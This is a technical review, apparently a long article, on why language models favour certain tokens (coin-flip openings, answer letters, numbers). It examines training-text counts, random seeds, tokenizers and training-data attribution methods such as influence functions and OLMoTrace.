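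Llama 3 began 638 of 655 coin-flip sequences with HTHH, including every sequence at temperatures up to 0.6. A fair coin would do this once in 16 sequences on average. In a smaller version of the model, the first two flips were always the same. HTHH is not a common string in the text. It was rarer than HTHT in all six corpora, and it opened only 3 of 54 short flip sequences on the statistics site. Llama 3.1 has the same tokenizer but doesn't favor this opening, so Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that the cause lies in training, though they could not find where.

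They tested only tuned models, not the base versions, so they may have been searching the wrong text. In West and Potts's test, Llama 3.1 avoided repeated numbers only after tuning. If excessive switching between heads and tails also begins in post-training, it would come from example answers or rewards, and counts from web pages would not reveal it. The next step would be to have the base version of Llama 3 simulate 20 coin flips and see whether the sequence starts with HTHH.

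### Popularity: a trace that partly worked

Counts are better at predicting which names a model ranks as popular. Mozafari and colleagues used their index of Olmo 3's training text to count mentions of people, places, organisations, works of art and products. From 5,000 random names of each type, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. They showed pairs of names to two tuned Olmo models, asked which was more popular, and combined the answers into a ranking.

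The rank correlation between the models' rankings and the number of mentions was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model. When Mozafari and colleagues asked for a popularity score for each name instead, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.75.

These figures overstate how well the counts predict individual judgements, because the sample leaves out everything between the most and the least mentioned names. If a model could always tell the two groups apart but ordered the names within each group at random, the correlation would already be 0.75. Within the groups, the correlations were much lower:

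| | 7B model | 32B model | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 200 least mentioned | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 200 most mentioned | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Each figure is the rank correlation with the number of mentions in the training text, averaged over the five types of name.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow real popularity, which they measure by Wikipedia page views. The table can't establish this, because it compares the judgements and the page views with the counts but not with each other. The row for the least mentioned names is still suggestive. The models' judgements are weakly related to how often the text mentions these names, while page views are almost unrelated to it, so the models may have learned something from the text itself.

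Counting is better suited to this question than to coin flips. A name refers to much the same thing wherever it occurs, so all its mentions are relevant. Some names also occur vastly more often than others, so the differences are easy to detect. And the question has a sensible answer, for which frequency is reasonable evidence because popular people and places get more mentions. This makes the study a weaker guide to preferences among equally good tokens, though it does show that a link with pretraining counts can persist after post-training.

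In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked whether popularity also affects multiple-choice answers. They kept the questions and correct answers the same but replaced the wrong options with more popular ones, again judged by Wikipedia page views. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 55.4%, while Llama 3 8B's hardly changed, from 44.9% to 45.5%. They did not count mentions in any training text, so we can't tell from this study whether frequency caused the drop.

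### The missing count of option letters

Researchers have for years attributed preferences for option letters to how often the letters occur. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found that 13 of 26 small open models answered A almost every time, and that 11 of these still did so when the options were reordered. They suggested that models favour A because it is also an English word. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that A may be more common in English than D. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time when it wrote questions, and suggests that GPT-4o's training data contained exams with similar answer keys.

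None of these works includes a count. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the option letters or answer keys in a pretraining corpus with the letter preferences of a model trained on it.

Two papers come close to comparing a model's letter preferences with letter counts in training text. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) compares letter choices with the test's answer key, not with counts from training text. Jais, a model for Arabic and English, chose C for 49% of the English questions, although C was correct for only 22%. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) searches large text collections, but for the content of the options instead of their letters.

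The best evidence for the frequency explanation is still an experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. When they replaced the label B with I, small models switched their preference from A to I. They also tried labels that are about equally common in written English, such as R, S, N and L. Significant preferences for particular labels then became somewhat less widespread, as the explanation predicts, but didn't disappear, and preferences for particular positions became stronger. The researchers relied on general knowledge about English and didn't count the labels in the models' training text.

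The missing count would require a base model whose whole training text is public, including the midtraining data, such as Olmo 3. Counting every letter A would be useless, because most occurrences are in ordinary words. A narrower search can also pick up text unrelated to exams. For example, Izzo's list of frequent strings includes a question mark followed by a blank line and "A:", which occurs 5.9 million times in the Pile, probably because "A" stands for "answer" on question-and-answer pages. Such text might teach a model to prefer A after a question without any connection to exams, but no one appears to have tested this either.

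The search would therefore have to find real multiple-choice questions and record the options and the correct letter for each. A suffix array can't do this alone, because it finds only exact strings and every question is worded differently. Researchers could use it to retrieve documents that contain all the expected labels and a phrase such as "Answer:", then extract the answers with a separate program and check a sample by hand.

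Researchers would also need to separate questions by their number of options. Suppose half the questions have four options, half have two, and every answer key is perfectly balanced. A and B would then each be correct 37.5% of the time, and C and D 12.5% each. A model that copied these overall shares would seem to have a strong preference for A and B, even though no test writer favoured them. The relevant shares are those among four-option questions.

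The test of the model should use the same formats as the training text, make each letter correct equally often and shuffle the labels. The counts from the text and the model's scores should also include the same spellings of each letter. For example, on Arabic questions, Jais chose C 60% of the time under one way of scoring the letters and 29% of the time when only Latin letters counted.

A match in a single format would be weak evidence, because a random ordering of four letters has a one in 24 chance of matching. Comparing several formats would be much more informative. If the most common letter in the training text differs between answers written as "Answer: B" and answers written as "(B)", the model's preferred letter should differ between those formats too. If the preference came from general letter frequency instead, it should be the same in both formats.

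The comparison should include models of several sizes trained on the same text. Llama 2 7B and 13B have nearly opposite preferences, so a single count could not have predicted both.

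## Can a preference arise from something other than the training text?

Llama 2 7B and 13B learned from the same text, so something else must have contributed to their opposite preferences among answer letters. The models differ in size and in their random initial weights. Models from different developers usually also have different tokenizers.

### Preferences before any training

A model can consistently prefer certain tokens before it has seen any training text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* tested small, untrained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers gave a model 2,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which of about 50,000 tokens had the highest logit after each one. By chance alone, the most common top token would typically come first two or three times. In the untrained model, it came first 58.5 times as often, or after about 6% of the sequences.

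That figure describes how often a token ranked first, not how probable it was. Judging from the size of the random weights, the top-ranked token in such a model typically has a probability of about 0.02%, which is nine times what it would be if all tokens were equally likely but still so low that the token would rarely appear in sampled text.

The researchers then varied the model, the seed and the length of the input:

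| Untrained model | Seed | Favourite's share, 64-token inputs | Favourite's share, 1,024-token inputs | Same favourite at both lengths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 style | 42 | 2.60% | 5.20% | No |
| Small GPT-2 style | 43 | 3.00% | 6.75% | Yes |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters | 42 | 3.95% | 6.35% | Yes |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters | 43 | 5.20% | 10.20% | Yes |
| Small LLaMA style | 42 | 0.06% | 0.07% | No |
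| Small LLaMA style | 43 | 0.09% | 0.07% | No |

The two seeds never had the same favourite token. Both seeds had the same token vectors, so the difference came from the random weights in the layers between input and output.

The paper describes the effect as consistent across designs, but it was tiny in the LLaMA-style model. The favourite token there ranked first after six to nine of 10,000 sequences, and by chance alone some token would typically do so four or five times. The small effect matters because many current open models are closer to LLaMA's design than to GPT-2's.

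### Where the starting preference comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through many layers. A token's logit depends on how closely the final vector points in that token's direction. If unrelated inputs produce final vectors that point in similar directions, the same few tokens will keep ranking first. In a test of 100 untrained models, the token that best matched the average direction was also the most frequent prediction in 76% of them.

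Each layer uses attention to combine information from different tokens, then a feed-forward network to process each token separately. The similarity begins in the feed-forward network, which applies an activation function to its numbers. ReLU, a simple activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for two unrelated random vectors. To compute it, we multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the products. For unrelated vectors, the products are negative as often as positive, so they cancel out. After ReLU, no entry is negative and nothing cancels. If U and V are independent entries from a standard normal distribution, the expected similarity becomes

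E[ReLU(U) × ReLU(V)] / E[ReLU(U)²] = (1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

A second ReLU layer raises the similarity to about 0.49, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added. A symmetric function such as tanh keeps negative numbers negative, so the products still cancel and the similarity stays at zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother version of ReLU that is also asymmetric.

Attention strengthens the effect. With random weights, it does little more than average the vectors of the tokens so far. After the first feed-forward layer, each vector has a part that all the vectors share and a part of its own. Averaging keeps the shared part and cancels much of the rest. If attention averages T tokens after one ReLU layer, the similarity between two unrelated inputs is

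T / (T + π − 1)

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Real models also add each layer's input back to its output. This preserves some of the differences between inputs, so the similarity grows more slowly.

To confirm the roles of the two parts, the researchers removed each in turn from a 12-layer model. The average similarity between unrelated inputs was 0.46 in the full model, 0.25 without attention and 0.0001 with attention alone. The attention-only model had no favourite tokens.

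The same reasoning may explain why the LLaMA-style model had such a weak preference. LLaMA's feed-forward network multiplies each activation by a second number. In an untrained model, that number is negative about as often as positive, so the products can cancel again.

### What survives training

The researchers trained a model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared it at several points during training with its untrained version. They compared the last layer of vectors instead of the predicted tokens, because training acts most directly on the predictions. They gave both versions the same random inputs and tracked the 50 vector entries that had been largest on average before training. The values of these entries correlated only weakly with their original values, but the correlations were generally higher than those with a model that had started from a different seed.

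A further experiment shows that the link comes from the starting weights. The researchers trained four models on the same text in the same order, varying only the starting weights. A statistical test linked each trained model to its own untrained version, with p-values below 0.01, but found no link at that threshold in four mismatched pairs.

Starting weights therefore have some lasting effect. These experiments don't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that the extreme token preference itself persists. They measured entries in hidden vectors on random inputs, and a weak correlation there might not change which token ranks first when a user asks a question.

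Random weights are also a poor explanation for a preference that many models share. They favour an arbitrary token from the whole vocabulary, and even among the four option letters, only about one seed in four would put A first. If preferences came from seeds, models would rarely agree, yet most of Ansari's base models favoured 7 when picking a number from 1 to 10. Seeds are a more likely explanation for preferences that differ between similar models, such as the letters favoured by the two sizes of Llama 2.

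Even then, the preference probably wouldn't have survived directly from the untrained model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed Pythia models with five seeds through training. For roughly the first 16 of 143,000 steps, the models gave every token in the vocabulary nearly equal probability. By about step 256, they predicted each token at roughly its overall frequency in the text, whatever the context, and models with different seeds had become much more alike. They then grew apart again until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. If models with different seeds prefer different answer letters, the difference is more likely to have arisen in this later period, because a preference for A after a question depends on context. The starting weights could still influence it by affecting how each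 model learns to use context.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* also tests a behavior that does seem to depend on the model's construction. Trained models often direct much of their attention to the first token of the input, whatever that token is. In an untrained model, attention averages each token's vector with those before it, and averaging i unrelated vectors divides their variance by i. The first token has nothing before it, so it keeps its full variance and stands out. The researchers rescaled the output of attention to even out the variance, then trained the model on the same text as an ordinary one. In one version, the behavior almost disappeared and the model predicted text about as well as the ordinary one.

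The training text alone therefore doesn't produce this pattern. But the rescaling stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment shows an effect of the architecture rather than of particular starting weights. The experiment also concerns the first token of the whole input, which is rarely the first answer option, so it doesn't explain why some models favour that option.

### How much do predictions vary with the seed?

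*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to measure the overall effect of chance in training. It adds nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten seeds per size with the originals. Every version learned from the same text, but each seed changes both the order of the text and the starting weights, so comparing these models can't show which of the two caused a difference.

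Izzo compared how far a model's predictions are from those of a model trained with another seed with how far they are from the counts in the training text. The distance between seeds was larger on average in the 70-million-parameter models, but smaller in the two larger sizes that Izzo compared. Chance therefore mattered less in the larger models, though predictions from two seeds still typically differed by a moderate amount on a given context.

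The trend may not continue in much larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but did not release the intermediate versions.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found that after about step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest finished training about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds agreed most on common tokens and on words such as "the" and "of". They also agreed strongly on tokens that were highly predictable from the context. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than before training. A choice among four equally good letters is not predictable, so it is a case where seeds agree less.

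Researchers can easily miss this variation if they look only at average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If two models used four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they gave the same answer to about 62% of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues did not test whether different seeds favoured different letters.

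Some preferences seem to develop regardless of the seed. Between about steps 100 and 1,000, the models suddenly developed a strong preference for male words over female ones. We would expect this if the preference came from the text all the models shared, but van der Wal and colleagues caution that such measures of gender bias are unreliable.

Comparing only two seeds can also mislead. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in their loss during training and ended up less accurate than the others. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) shows that these two models' predictions were also unusually far from those of the other runs. Someone who compared one of them with a normal run would overestimate the usual effect of chance.

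### How much does a string gain from having its own token?

A tokenizer can make a string more or less probable by encoding it as one token or splitting it into several. We can't measure this effect by comparing strings that have their own tokens with strings that don't, because tokenizers give single tokens to common strings, which would be more probable anyway.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* avoids this problem by exploiting how tokenizers build their vocabularies. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 32,000. The last string to get a token and the first one left out are about equally common, so a sudden difference in the probabilities the model gives them must come from the tokenizer. Economists call this a regression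 discontinuity design.

Developers rarely publish which strings would have been added to the vocabulary next, so the researchers built their own tokenizers and trained their own models. They took about 5,000 strings around the vocabulary cutoff, fitted a trend to the model's average log-probability for each string, and measured the jump at the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings with their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those without. Having a token therefore made a string more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap in log-probability was about 1, or a factor of 2.7 in probability.

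A model that had learned the text perfectly would have no gap, because the text is the same however the tokenizer divides it. If an untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, a string with its own token is 32,000 times as likely as a string split into two tokens. Training removed most of this gap by step 2,000, but the gap then slowly grew again as the model improved.

The researchers averaged the log-probabilities over places where each string actually occurred, so these figures do not directly measure a preference between equally good answers. A string with its own token may be easier to predict where it belongs but no more probable where other strings would fit equally well.

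The effect can't explain preferences among A, B, C and D, since ordinary vocabularies include each letter as a single token. It more plausibly explains preferences among labels with several characters. If Command's vocabulary stores RV as one token but splits ZK into two, for example, the tokenizer could have contributed to its preference for RV. For numbers, the effect depends on the tokenizer. Some tokenizers split every number into digits and others group up to three digits together, so 17 and 19 are tokenized the same way. Tokenizers that learn their number tokens from frequency can store one number whole and split another, which could give the first an advantage.

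### How splitting can distort a fair choice

A tokenizer can also create a preference, even when the model gives every answer the same probability. A short token can be the start of many answers, and its probability is the sum of theirs.

Suppose a model gives each number from 1 to 20 a probability of 5%, and its tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Eleven of the 20 numbers begin with 1, so the probability that the first token is 1 must be 55%. The probability is 10% for 2, which begins both 2 and 20, and 5% for each of the other seven digits. At a temperature of 1, the model still produces each complete number 5% of the time.

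At a temperature of 0.5, the first token is 1 about 92% of the time, because halving the temperature squares the probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to 1. After a 1, the model is equally likely to stop or to add any one of the ten digits, and temperature doesn't change this. Each number that begins with 1 therefore has a probability of about 8.3%, while 7 has less than 0.8%. If each number had its own token, all of them would stay at 5% at this temperature. Settings that discard improbable tokens can cause a similar distortion, since they are more likely to remove a token that leads to only one answer.

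This only happens when the tokenizer splits the answers into smaller tokens. If the vocabulary includes "cat", the probability of "cat" doesn't add to the probability of "c", because the model has learned to write the whole word as one token.

The mechanism doesn't explain the preference for 7 in Satla and Nagaraj's tests, even though they requested a temperature of zero. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, only 1 and 10 share a first digit, so splitting would favour those two. The mechanism can't explain Ansari's figures either, because Ansari computed the probabilities of complete numbers at temperature 1.

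The same token can be an answer label or an ordinary word, which could affect some measurements of answer letters. The token "A" at the start of a reply may be the label A or the first word of a sentence such as "A heater gives off heat." Researchers who look only at the first token count both as the label. The same would apply to the label "I" in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' test. Researchers could check for this by including the probability that the reply stops after the letter, as Ansari did for numbers.

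### Tokens that the model hardly learned

Developers often reuse another model's tokenizer. Pythia, for instance, uses the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B. According to *Beyond Text Compression* (2025), this can cause unintended behaviour when the text used to build the tokenizer differs from the text used to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token, but if it almost never appears in the model's training text, the model has little chance to learn what the token means. Such "glitch tokens" can produce strange replies when they appear in a prompt. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

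Glitch tokens are easier to explain than most oddities in this field, because researchers can count how often each token occurs in the training text. Rarity can't explain a preference for A, 7 or 42, which occur constantly. It might partly explain why models behaved unpredictably when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the option letters with rare symbols, but confirming this would require counting those symbols in each model's training text.

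### How to separate these causes

Researchers can test whether chance causes a preference by training several models on the same text with the same tokenizer, changing only the random seed. They then ask each model to choose among A, B, C and D, with the labels shuffled and no answer better than another. If the models favour different letters, chance in training determined which letter each prefers. If they favour the same letter, the cause is something they share, such as the text, the tokenizer or the architecture.

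The ten seeds from van der Wal and colleagues are available for this test. If each seed favoured a letter at random, eight or more of the ten would favour the same letter only about once in 600 tests. If the seeds disagreed, researchers would need a second set of models to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the text order. They would hold one fixed and vary the other, as the fingerprint experiment in *Transformers Are Born Biased* did with starting weights.

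The equivalent test for tokenizers keeps the text the same and changes the tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released 14 models that make this possible in *TokSuite*. Each model has about a billion parameters, and all have the same architecture, mixture of training data and starting weights, including the vectors for any tokens that their vocabularies share. The tokenizers range from one with 259 tokens, most of which represent single bytes, to some with more than 256,000.

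So far, Altıntaş and colleagues have used the models to study how typos, unusual characters and other changes to the input affect performance, not which letters or numbers the models produce most often. Researchers could prompt all 14 models for a random number and compare those whose tokenizers split numbers into digits with those whose tokenizers don't. If the most common answers differed consistently between the two groups, the tokenizer would be a likely cause.

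Two things complicate the comparison. First, the models trained on different amounts of text. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others, so the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on about 471 gigabytes and the byte-level model on only about 100. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on equal amounts of text to check that this did not distort their own results, and researchers studying preferences would need a similar check. Second, each tokenizer has only one main model. Changing the tokenizer changes the whole course of training, so two models could end up with different favourites by chance, just as models trained from different seeds can.

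*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies the same design on a larger scale, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. Tokenizer choice affected how well the models predicted text in every language, and the effect tended to be larger for languages with less training data. Tokenizer choice may also matter more for unusual prompts, which have few close matches in the training text. However, the study measured prediction quality rather than preferences.

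For token preferences, the most informative experiment would be training models from several random seeds with each tokenizer. Researchers could then attribute a difference to the tokenizer only if it was larger than the differences between seeds that share a tokenizer. If a preference persisted across seeds and tokenizers, the main remaining candidates would be the text and the architecture, and researchers could test the text by altering it and training again.

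## Can a preference be traced to particular training documents?

Retraining a model without part of its training text is the most direct way to find out whether that part caused a preference. Nobody can do this for every document, because a modern training set has billions of them. Training data attribution methods instead use the existing model to estimate how individual documents affected its output.

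### The question behind influence functions

An influence function estimates how much a chosen output would change if one training document counted slightly more during training. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled it up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. The influence of a document z on an output f is

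I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and f can be any quantity that changes smoothly with them. For a preference between two answer letters, a natural choice is

f(θ) = logit of A − logit of B

Under softmax, this gap is also the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, so the logits of other tokens don't affect it. A document with a positive score pushes the model towards A, and one with a negative score pushes it towards B.

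The query gradient, ∇f, gives the rate at which the gap would grow as each weight rose. The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ), gives the same rate for the model's loss on document z. The minus sign appears because training lowers the loss. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks weight changes that would make the model much worse on other documents and allows larger changes where they would hardly affect those documents. Dividing I(z) by the number of training documents gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of z.

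An influence estimate can be checked by hand in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight is the logit gap between tokens A and B, and the training set has 100 documents, of which 62 end in A and 38 in B. Training brings the gap to log(62/38), or 0.49, so A's probability p is 0.62. The query gradient is 1, because the weight is the gap. The Hessian is p(1 − p), or 0.236, and the training gradient for a document that ends in A is −(1 − p), or −0.38. The influence is therefore 0.38/0.236, or 1.61. Dividing by the 100 documents gives a prediction that one more document ending in A would widen the gap by 0.0161. Retraining with that document widens it by log(63/62), or 0.0160, which is within 1% of the prediction.

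In this example, the 62 positive scores add up to 100 and the 38 negative ones add up to −100, so the total is zero. The total would also be zero for any other split, and for any model at the minimum of its loss, because the training gradients cancel out there. We therefore can't use influence scores to divide a preference, such as the 0.49 here, among the documents that produced it. The scores indicate only whether slightly more or less of a document would raise or lower the preference, and by how much.

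### Making the calculation feasible

A real model's Hessian is far too large to compute because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 quintillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. One table summarises the numbers that enter the layer, and the other summarises the gradients at its output. They applied this only to the feed-forward networks and left out attention.

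The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore instead estimated how the model would change if it learned from one more document while staying close to its current weights and predictions. In tests on models with up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC estimated this change about as accurately as a much slower method. Grosse and colleagues did not compare its estimates with retraining, which would have required too much computation.

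For most of its experiments, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which is only a fraction of the pretraining text. It found that a passage had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the same is true of option letters, pages where A follows something like a question should matter much more than pages where A merely occurs.

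Gradient-projection methods save time by compressing each document's gradient once and storing it for all later queries. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called TrackStar. It shrinks each gradient from billions of entries to 65,536 using a random projection that roughly preserves the angles between gradients. It also reduces components that are large in nearly every gradient and rescales each gradient to the same length, so that a few unusual documents don't dominate every ranking. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues could search the full training corpus of 365 million passages (160 billion tokens). The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

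For 51.5% of 5,415 factual prompts, TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages included one that supported the fact. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, achieved 84.5%. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. One extra training step on a passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.1 percentage points for TrackStar's choices and 0.8 for BM25's. This test takes less computation than retraining, but it measures what a passage adds to a finished model, which may differ from what the model would have lost without it.

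Many of the influential passages did not contain the fact in question. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, one of the most influential passages was a notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English and certain other languages. Chang and colleagues think such passages may strengthen the model's general tendency to give a common answer.

We would want this kind of evidence for a token preference, but TrackStar might be poorly suited to finding it. TrackStar reduces whatever the gradients of the test prompts have in common, so that the wording of the prompt template doesn't dominate the results. If a model favours A on all multiple-choice questions, the prompts have that preference in common too, so the correction could remove part of the signal.

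### How accurate are the estimates?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked attribution against retraining. They trained models of GPT-2's design on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They selected test sentences that the full model got right and the retrained one got wrong, and checked whether the influence scores pointed to the missing sentences. Because scoring every sentence would have taken too much computation, they searched samples of about 5 million.

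Their main score is close to the A-minus-B query. For each training sentence, they subtracted its influence on an incorrect test sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on a nearly identical correct one, such as "The boy hurt himself". They rescaled the influences before subtracting, so the score isn't exactly the influence on the difference.

Accuracy depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. The best result was 51% for two other patterns and only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", on which BM25 scored 100%. The best result for facts was 35%. Many of the remaining sentences were still related to the test sentence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

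In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution methods work when several documents teach the same fact. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK, an earlier gradient-projection method, ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of them were in TRAK's top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were 70% and 45%.

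Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way these methods score documents. Only a few tokens in a document taught the model the fact, and averaging over all the tokens diluted their contribution. The usual loss gradient for a token is also proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes very little, even if it states the fact. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one based on the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the 1 − p factor. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. The two changes together raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

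Averaging would also be a serious problem for option letters, because a page with a multiple-choice question may contain one answer letter among hundreds of other tokens. The factor 1 − p should matter less when the model is unsure which letter comes next.

Yu and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing collection of facts and retrained the model. A larger drop in accuracy means the method had found more of the documents that mattered. When they removed the most documents, the drop was 30% with the original EK-FAC and 46% with both changes.

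| Study | Model | Text searched | Check on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 810 million to 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million passages, a fraction of the corpus | No retraining |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | All 160 billion tokens | One extra training step |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium designs | Samples of about 5 million sentences | Retraining; at best 30% to 86% of the top ten contained the grammatical pattern |
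| Yu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, finetuned | All finetuning documents | Known sources, plus retraining on a second dataset |

Nobody has yet checked these methods by retraining a large model on trillions of tokens, and results at smaller scales are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing a language model's data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no single attribution method was best at every task.

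Methods such as MAGIC and SOURCE, which track a document's effect through the steps of training, may agree more closely with retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues left them out because they don't scale well to many queries. That matters less for token preferences, since the gap between A and B is a single query, but tracking effects through a long pretraining run would still take a lot of computation.

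### Why exact matches do not help

Some tools look for exact matches between a model's reply and its training text instead of estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a corpus index to search the full training data of three OLMo models, including the post-training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

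For each position in the reply, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in the training data. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products. These runs are usually long or contain rare words. The number of runs it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the reply, rounded up. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.

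This works well for distinctive phrases. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

Matching a single letter doesn't help explain why the model preferred it. If the whole reply is "A", the tool keeps that one token and retrieves ten random documents from the enormous number that contain it, and it would do the same for "B". In a longer reply, a phrase such as "The answer is A" consists of common words, so the tool would probably discard it in favour of something rarer.

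*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) illustrates the problem using OLMo-2's moral judgements. Of the tokens that OLMoTrace matched, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in its decision. A small share is expected because decisions are short, but the decision is also the part that a token preference affects.

Short matches are a problem even when a reply has a single true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not establish that a document caused the output.

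### When the cause is spread over billions of documents

Even a perfect attribution method may find no individual document that explains a preference for a common token. Suppose the one-weight model learned from a billion documents instead of 100, still split 62 to 38. The gap between A and B would again be 0.49, but each document ending in A would push it up by only 1.6 billionths. Real documents vary more, so some would rank above others, but even the highest-ranked one could have a negligible effect.

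Retraining could not confirm such a small effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a training set determines a distribution of possible models, because results vary with the random seed. They add that removing one document from a large set hardly shifts this distribution, and conclude that comparisons between models trained with and without a single document are "not broken, just noisy".

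If the gap between A and B had a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, we would need about 8 quadrillion training runs with the document, and as many without it, just to make the standard error as small as the effect.

Groups of documents are much easier to test. Removing a tenth of the documents that end in A would narrow the gap by about 0.105. With 16 runs of each kind, that is three times the standard error.

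Adding up the scores of individual documents doesn't always give the effect of removing them as a group. In the original model with 100 documents, removing 24 of the 62 that end in A leaves an even split, so the gap falls by 0.49. Adding the 24 individual estimates predicts a fall of only 0.39. The sum is too low because each removal increases the effect of the next, while the formula gives every removal the same effect.

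Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend influence to groups of training examples and to properties of the distribution of outputs across training runs other than its average. In a test with images of handwritten digits, they identified training examples whose removal changed how much a model's output varied between runs but hardly changed its average. A similar effect could matter for option letters. If half the seeds produced a strong preference for A and the other half an equally strong preference for B, the average gap would be zero, and a search based on the average would miss documents that produce a strong preference for either letter. The experiments used small datasets, so we don't know how well the method would work for language models.

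### Are the causes really that diffuse?

Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence in their 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. But even the top passages had limited effects. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplied the probability of the model's whole answer by about 2.7. No passage reached 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the answers came from the combined contributions of many passages.

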